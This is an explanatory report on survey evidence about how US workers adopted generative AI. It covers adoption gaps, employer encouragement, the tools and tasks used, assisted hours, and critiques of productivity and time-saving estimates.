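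These patterns matter for inequality because inequality rose after the PC spread. Computers replaced routine work done by middle-skilled people and made highly skilled people more productive. The economist David Autor has argued that generative AI could instead narrow the gaps between workers. The 2024 data offer little support for this so far, since the people who used generative AI most were already better educated and better paid.

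Adoption rates don't measure who gains from generative AI. Office workers were among the heaviest early users of computers, which later replaced routine work like theirs. Generative AI could also help less skilled workers more per hour of use than more skilled workers, which would narrow pay gaps even if fewer of them used it. There is still little evidence on how it affects jobs. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear link between AI adoption and changes in employment.

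### Employer encouragement

In the August data, 82.9 percent of workers whose employers encouraged them to use generative AI did so, compared with 7.1 percent of other workers. This was the widest gap in the data. About four in five users reported such encouragement.

The two rates average out to roughly the rate for all workers, so "the rest" must include people who said they had never heard of generative AI. All of them counted as non-users, which lowers the 7.1 percent figure. If they were a fifth of all workers, the rate among workers who knew of generative AI but reported no encouragement was nearer 10 percent, which still leaves a very large gap.

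Encouragement alone would reach about 0.57 on the scale where gender, age, education and occupation together reach 0.13. Part of this link must be causal, because an employer who pays for a licence, offers training or just gives permission removes obstacles. But a link this strong suggests that the answers about encouragement and use partly measure the same thing. Somebody who uses ChatGPT every day will remember the memo recommending it, while a colleague with no interest may have deleted it unread. Managers may endorse a tool after noticing that half the team already uses it. And a software company is likely both to encourage AI and to employ people who would have used it anyway.

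*Mind the Gap* reports that adoption is closely linked to employers' encouragement, both within and across countries, and to how firms manage their staff. Because the link appears well beyond one American survey, it is unlikely to be a quirk of the August data. It still doesn't show whether encouragement leads to adoption or the other way around. A better test would follow the same workers before and after their employer began encouraging them to use AI, or compare offices of one company where encouragement began at different times.

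### Which gaps lasted

Rates for small groups varied widely between surveys. The rate for arts, entertainment and sports fell from 51.0 percent in June to 30.6 percent in August, but it is very unlikely that two in five of those users stopped using generative AI at work within two months. If these workers made up 2 percent of each sample, roughly their share of the workforce, the June survey included about 31 of them and the August survey about 64. The standard margin of error on the change would then be about 21 points, enough to account for the entire drop.

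Generative AI use in management occupations rose from 36.9 to 49.0 percent over the same two months. Management is a much larger group, so chance is a weaker explanation, but Bick and colleagues had also improved their coding of occupations between the surveys. The management rate in the pooled 2024 data was 42 percent, which implies a rate of only about 36 percent in November, so the August figure looks unusually high. The rate in computing fell similarly, to 43 percent in the pooled data, while the rate in business and finance held steady at 41 percent.

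The gender gap also narrowed. The February 2025 revision gives the gap as 7.5 points in its text, but the rates in its chart, 29.1 percent for men and 23.5 percent for women, differ by 5.6. Since the August gap was 8.9 points, the November gap must have been two or three points, about the margin of error in a single survey. Men had the higher rate in all three 2024 surveys, but the August figure is probably too high as a general estimate of the gap.

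The education gap is the best supported, as graduates used generative AI at work at around twice the rate of other workers in every 2024 survey. The age gap that holds when the August and November data are pooled is between workers under 50 and those 50 and over, who used it less. Workers under 30 were level with those in their thirties in August, but slightly behind those in their thirties and forties in the pooled data.

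For later waves, FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database, has separate series by industry and occupation. The information industry kept its lead, but its estimates are noisy. On the revised basis, Bick and colleagues estimate that 64.7 percent of its workers used generative AI at work in the third quarter of 2024, 56.6 percent in the fourth and 70.3 percent a year later. The ranking of detailed occupations changed little between August 2025 and May 2026, with computing and management jobs near the top and cleaning, food service and manual jobs near the bottom.

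Evidence on gender and age after 2024 comes from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which is based on polls of all US adults about AI in their personal lives rather than at work. Women's use rose faster than men's during 2025, closing part of the gap. Use among people aged 45 to 59 rose from 50 percent in April to 66 percent in November.

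## Which tools people used, for which tasks and for how long

In August 2024, ChatGPT had far more users than any other generative AI product, and writing was the most common use at work. Most users spent less than an hour on generative AI on the days they used it. Bick and colleagues first estimated that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all US work hours. They later raised this range and began asking users how much time the tools saved them.

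### Products

Users picked from a list of products and could choose several. The shares here are of all respondents, including non-users.

| Product, August 2024, original paper | Percent of all adults 18–64 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.5 |
| Gemini | 16.3 |
| Tools embedded in other software, such as Microsoft Copilot | 13.6 |
| GitHub Copilot (helps programmers write code) | 5.3 |
| Midjourney (images) | 4.3 |
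| Scribe (step-by-step guides) | 4.3 |
| Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) | 3.9 |
| Synthesia (video) | 3.0 |
| Other | 3.5 |

The shares of respondents who named each product add up to 82.7 percent, but only 39.4 percent of respondents used generative AI, so the average user named about two products. About 72 percent of users named ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT figure is close to that of another online survey. In April 2024, Fletcher and Nielsen found that 18 percent of US adults used ChatGPT at least weekly. Bick and colleagues found that 19 percent had used it in the previous week in their pooled 2024 surveys, before correcting for question order. The GitHub Copilot figure looks too high, because it would mean that more than one adult in twenty used a programmer's tool, when only about 4 percent of American workers have computing jobs. Some respondents may have confused it with Microsoft Copilot.

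### Tasks

Respondents who had used generative AI for work in the previous week chose the tasks it had helped with from a list of ten. They then ranked those tasks by how helpful it had been.

| Work task, August 2024, original paper (percent of last week's users) | Used it for this | Ranked this first or second |
|---|---|---|
| Writing communications | 56.9 | 38.4 |
| Searching for facts or information | 49.4 | 17.7 |
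| Documentation or detailed instructions | 47.8 | 13.6 |
| Interpreting, translating or summarising | 47.1 | 23.0 |
| Administrative tasks | 45.7 | 26.8 |
| Coding software | 42.3 | 13.8 |
| Data analysis or visualisation | 37.1 | 8.3 |
| Support with customers or coworkers | 30.1 | 11.6 |
| Developing new ideas | 29.6 | 13.2 |
| Tutoring or educational assistance | 24.9 | 3.5 |

The average user ticked about four tasks. Two thirds of those who used generative AI for writing ranked writing first or second, compared with fewer than three in ten of those who used it for documentation or instructions. The ranking is a rough guide because anyone who ticked only one or two tasks automatically put those tasks in the top two.

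These percentages are shares of users, and only 24.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job that week. About one in seven of all workers (0.242 × 56.9 = 13.8 percent) therefore used it for writing.

An estimated 10.2 percent of all workers used generative AI for coding, which is hard to believe. Only half of computing staff used it for work at all, so they can account for about two of those ten percentage points. Scientists, engineers and analysts write code too, and some respondents may have counted spreadsheet formulas. Hurried respondents could also have taken the label "Coding software" to mean almost any work with software.

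Later data also suggest that the figure is too high. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 11.5 percent of workers are in occupations that involve designing computer systems or applications. In surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, 51.9 percent of the people who did this work used generative AI for it. Those users are at most 6 percent of all workers, even though use at work was by then well above its 2024 level. Designing systems isn't quite the same as coding, but the gap between the two figures is large.

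Outside work, people who had used generative AI in the previous week most often used it for personal assistance such as lists and schedules (41.0 percent), ideas for creative projects (40.8) and writing (37.8). Writing again ranked highest for helpfulness, with 26.8 percent placing it first or second, ahead of interpreting and summarising (22.8) and personal assistance (21.1). Of these users, 31.8 percent had used generative AI for health and wellness, which is about 8 percent of all adults under 65.

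### Minutes of use and assisted hours

On the days they used generative AI for work, 23.4 percent of users spent less than 15 minutes on it, 51.5 percent spent 15 to 59 minutes, and 25.1 percent spent an hour or more. Among those who used it every workday, 41.8 percent spent at least an hour a day. Outside work, 15.4 percent of users spent that long.

Bick and colleagues combined these answers with the number of days of use and the hours each person worked to estimate assisted hours, the share of all work hours during which workers were actively using generative AI. Because the answers were ranges, they calculated a lower and an upper bound for each worker. Take someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on some of those days for 15 to 60 minutes. At the least, this means one day and 15 minutes, and at the most four days and 59 minutes a day:

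- Lower bound: 1 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.6 percent of the worker's hours
- Upper bound: 4 × 0.98 / 40 = 9.8 percent

Adding up all workers, including the 76 percent with no use that week, gave 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours.

The lower bound looks too low given the paper's own figures. Of all workers, 10.6 percent used generative AI every workday, and 41.8 percent of these spent at least an hour a day on it. If they worked 40-hour weeks, they alone would account for at least 0.106 × 0.418 × 5/40 = 0.55 percent of all work hours. The upper bound is uncertain because "more than an hour" has no natural limit, and the paper does not give the limit it used.

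In November 2024 the researchers split that top answer into "1 to 4 hours" and "more than 4 hours". The share of users reporting more than an hour a day rose from 25.1 percent in August to 38.7 percent. Having two long answers to choose from probably made long use seem more normal, or made people think harder about their day. Habits are unlikely to have changed that much in three months. Bick and colleagues' later work leaves August 2024 out of its series on hours because the answers are not comparable.

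In the February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues used only the November survey and estimated that 1.3 to 5.4 percent of all work hours were assisted by generative AI. Among people who had used it that week, the share was 6.0 to 24.9 percent. In the journal version, they corrected for question order and estimated 1 to 7 percent of all work hours for late 2024.

### The first productivity estimate

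To get from assisted hours to productivity, Bick and colleagues needed to know how much more people get done in an hour with generative AI. They took this from five studies:

| What the study examined | Productivity gain (percent) |
|---|---|
| An AI assistant that helped workers with conversations | 14 |
| Strategy consultants on tasks suited to AI | 25 |
| Software developers using GitHub Copilot | 26 |
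| Professionals writing with ChatGPT | 40 |
| Programmers doing one coding task with GitHub Copilot | 56 |

The median is 26 percent, which Bick, Blandin and Deming rounded to 25. Multiplying 25 percent by the two bounds on assisted hours, 0.5 and 3.5 percent, gives a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

They call this calculation "extremely speculative". It assumes that small studies of selected tasks apply to everything people do with generative AI. People have probably also started with the uses that help most, so further use may bring smaller gains, although better technology could offset this. The result also depends heavily on the choice of study, and using the lowest and highest of the five results would give a range of 0.07 to 2.0 percent.

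### Users' own estimates of time saved

In November 2024 the researchers used a more direct method, asking users how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without generative AI. Of those who had used it that week, 33.2 percent said an hour or less, 26.4 percent two hours, 20.0 percent three hours and 20.4 percent four hours or more. A third of those who used it every workday reported saving at least four hours.

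Bick and colleagues divided the hours each person saved by the hours they worked. On average, users saved 5.4 percent of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4 percent of work hours.

They then estimated what this could mean for the economy's output. An hour saved by a highly paid worker should add more to output than an hour saved by a poorly paid one, assuming that wages reflect what people produce. So they weighted hours by wages:

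gain in output ≈ labour's share × (sum of wage × hours saved) / (sum of wage × hours worked)

Suppose an economy has two workers who each work 40 hours a week. One earns $60 an hour and saves two hours, and the other earns $20 an hour and saves none. Together they save 2 of 80 hours, or 2.5 percent. Weighted by wages, the saving is $120 of $3,200, or 3.75 percent, because the better-paid worker saves all the time.

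Weighting by earnings also raised the saving in the survey data, from 1.4 to 1.9 percent, because users earned more than average. The last step multiplies this by labour's share, because output also depends on capital such as buildings and machines, which the formula holds fixed. With a share of 0.57, taken from the economist Daron Acemoglu, the potential gain is 1.9 × 0.57 = 1.1 percent. If firms expanded their capital in step with the extra labour, the gain in the same model would be 1.9 percent.

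Acemoglu had estimated a gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, using predictions of which tasks AI could help with. The 1.1 percent, however, refers to use in late 2024.

Bick and colleagues checked the reported time savings by calculating how much each hour of use would have to raise productivity to produce them. The result, 33 percent, is close to the average of 27 percent in experiments. This is weaker support than it appears, because the calculation uses the midpoint of the bounds on the share of work hours assisted by AI. Without the wage weights, savings of 1.4 percent imply a gain of 26 percent per hour of use at the upper bound (1.4 / 5.4) and 108 percent at the lower bound (1.4 / 1.3). The experiments fit the reported savings well only if true use was in the upper part of that range.

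### Do the savings show up in output or pay?

Saved time raises output only if people spend it working. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick and colleagues say that workers may instead spend it on leisure at work, especially if their employers don't know they are using AI. Workers would be better off, but productivity would not rise. If they kept half the saved time for themselves, the potential productivity gain would fall from 1.1 to about 0.55 percent.

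Users' reports of time saved may also be wrong, because they have to guess how long the same week's work would have taken without generative AI. The answer options, which Bick and colleagues list in their November 2025 slides, run from "less than 1 additional hour" to "more than 4". There is no option for lost time, so someone who spent an afternoon correcting a chatbot's mistakes still counts as having saved a little. But the question also misses gains in quality, so someone who wrote a better report in the usual time counts as having saved nothing.

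Evidence from outside the survey is thin. *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (May 2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF, noted that official statistics showed no marked rise in productivity from generative AI. This is weak evidence against an estimated gain of 1.1 percent, because spread over the two years after ChatGPT's release, that is about half a point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

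According to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the St. Louis Fed found in November 2025 that an industry's productivity grew 2.7 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of time saved. The correlation was only 0.32, so time savings account for about a tenth of the variation in productivity growth between industries. The relationship is also suspiciously large, since saving 1 percent of hours should raise output per hour by only about 1 percent. Industries that use a lot of generative AI, such as information services, were probably growing more productive for other reasons too.

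In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment and Productivity* (2026), firms in the bank's region that used AI said it cut the time spent on routine work and helped them produce more with the same staff. Most were still experimenting with AI or using it in limited ways, and the gains are again self-reported, this time by managers.

For pay, the surveys show only the wage premium among users, whose cause is unclear.

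Reported time savings have grown since 2024. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the latest figures from the researchers' tracker, which uses single estimates instead of bounds.

| Version | Survey | Hours assisted (percent) | Hours saved (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | August 2024 | 0.5–3.5 | not asked |
| February 2025 revision | November 2024 | 1.3–5.4 | 1.4 |
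| Journal version, 2026 | Late 2024 | 1–7 | 1.4 |
| Tracker, first figures | Late 2024 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Tracker, latest figures | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3 | 2.2 |

Bick and colleagues found that, among people who use generative AI for work, average weekly hours of use stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026. The increase in assisted hours therefore came mostly from new users. The FRED Blog instead interprets the increase as existing users relying on generative AI more heavily.

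### How general is the technology?

In 2024 Bick and colleagues called generative AI a general-purpose technology, in the sense that people use it in a wide range of occupations and tasks. Economists usually also expect such a technology to keep improving and to lead to inventions in the industries that adopt it, as electricity did. The August 2024 survey measured only the range of uses, by asking about ten broad tasks. A quarter of weekly users used generative AI even for the least common task, tutoring, but they were only 6 percent of all workers.

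*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* measures breadth in much more detail. The researchers surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. After identifying each person's occupation, they showed them its ten most important tasks from O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department that lists about 2,000 detailed work activities. Respondents ticked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI then marked the ones it regularly helped with. The rate for a task is the share of people performing it who use generative AI for it. The 2024 survey had no such rate because respondents were not asked which tasks they performed.

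| Share of workers using generative AI | Percent of occupations | Percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 percent | over 80 | over 40 |
| More than 50 percent | 40 | under 3 |
| More than 70 percent | 16 | 0 |

Bick and colleagues describe generative AI use across tasks as widespread but shallow. The task with the highest rate of use was reading documents to gather technical information, at 61.3 percent. No one reported using it for some tasks, such as driving trucks and collecting biological specimens from patients.

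This supports the 2024 claim about breadth across occupations, but it supports only a more modest claim about tasks. Generative AI helps some people with a great many kinds of work, but hardly any kind has majority use. This is partly because only about 42 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in these four surveys, so few tasks could have had majority use unless users were heavily concentrated in them. Narrow tasks will also have lower rates than a broad category like writing.

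The most extreme rates call for some caution because the data include occupations with as few as 20 respondents. For a rate near 50 percent, a sample that small has a margin of error of about 22 points. Chance may explain some of the more surprising results, such as the 60.7 percent rate among construction equipment operators, whose predicted rate was 19.5 percent.

Records of what people type into chatbots show a different mix of tasks from the survey. When OpenAI's researchers sorted ChatGPT messages into O*NET activities, 15.1 percent fell under editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list this activity. Bick and colleagues argue that a classifier without information on the user's job would label a lawyer's request to tidy up a contract as editing, while under O*NET it would count as drafting legal documents. So the survey is better for linking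 use to occupations, and chat records may be better for identifying the basic activity, such as editing or searching. In both sources, writing is among the most common uses.

People doing the same task also differ a great deal in whether they use generative AI. The task explains about 11 percent of the variation in use, and the task and the person together explain 44 percent. Some of the difference between people may come from how they answer surveys, since some respondents tick more boxes than others, but Bick and colleagues think learning is an important part. Among current users, those who were already using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation who performed the same number of tasks.

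Early users may be more enthusiastic about AI, so the researchers also tried a test that depends less on enthusiasm. For each worker, they looked at how often other people used generative AI for that worker's other tasks. Workers whose other tasks were popular uses of AI were more likely to use it for the remaining task too. By this estimate, a 10-percentage-point rise in use on a worker's other tasks raises use on the remaining task by 5 to 7 points. The test assumes that workers whose tasks are popular uses of AI aren't more enthusiastic about it to begin with. That is doubtful, because the test compares workers only within broad occupation groups, or without accounting for occupation at all. If the learning explanation is right, today's newer users should use AI more within each task as they gain experience, even if the models don't improve.
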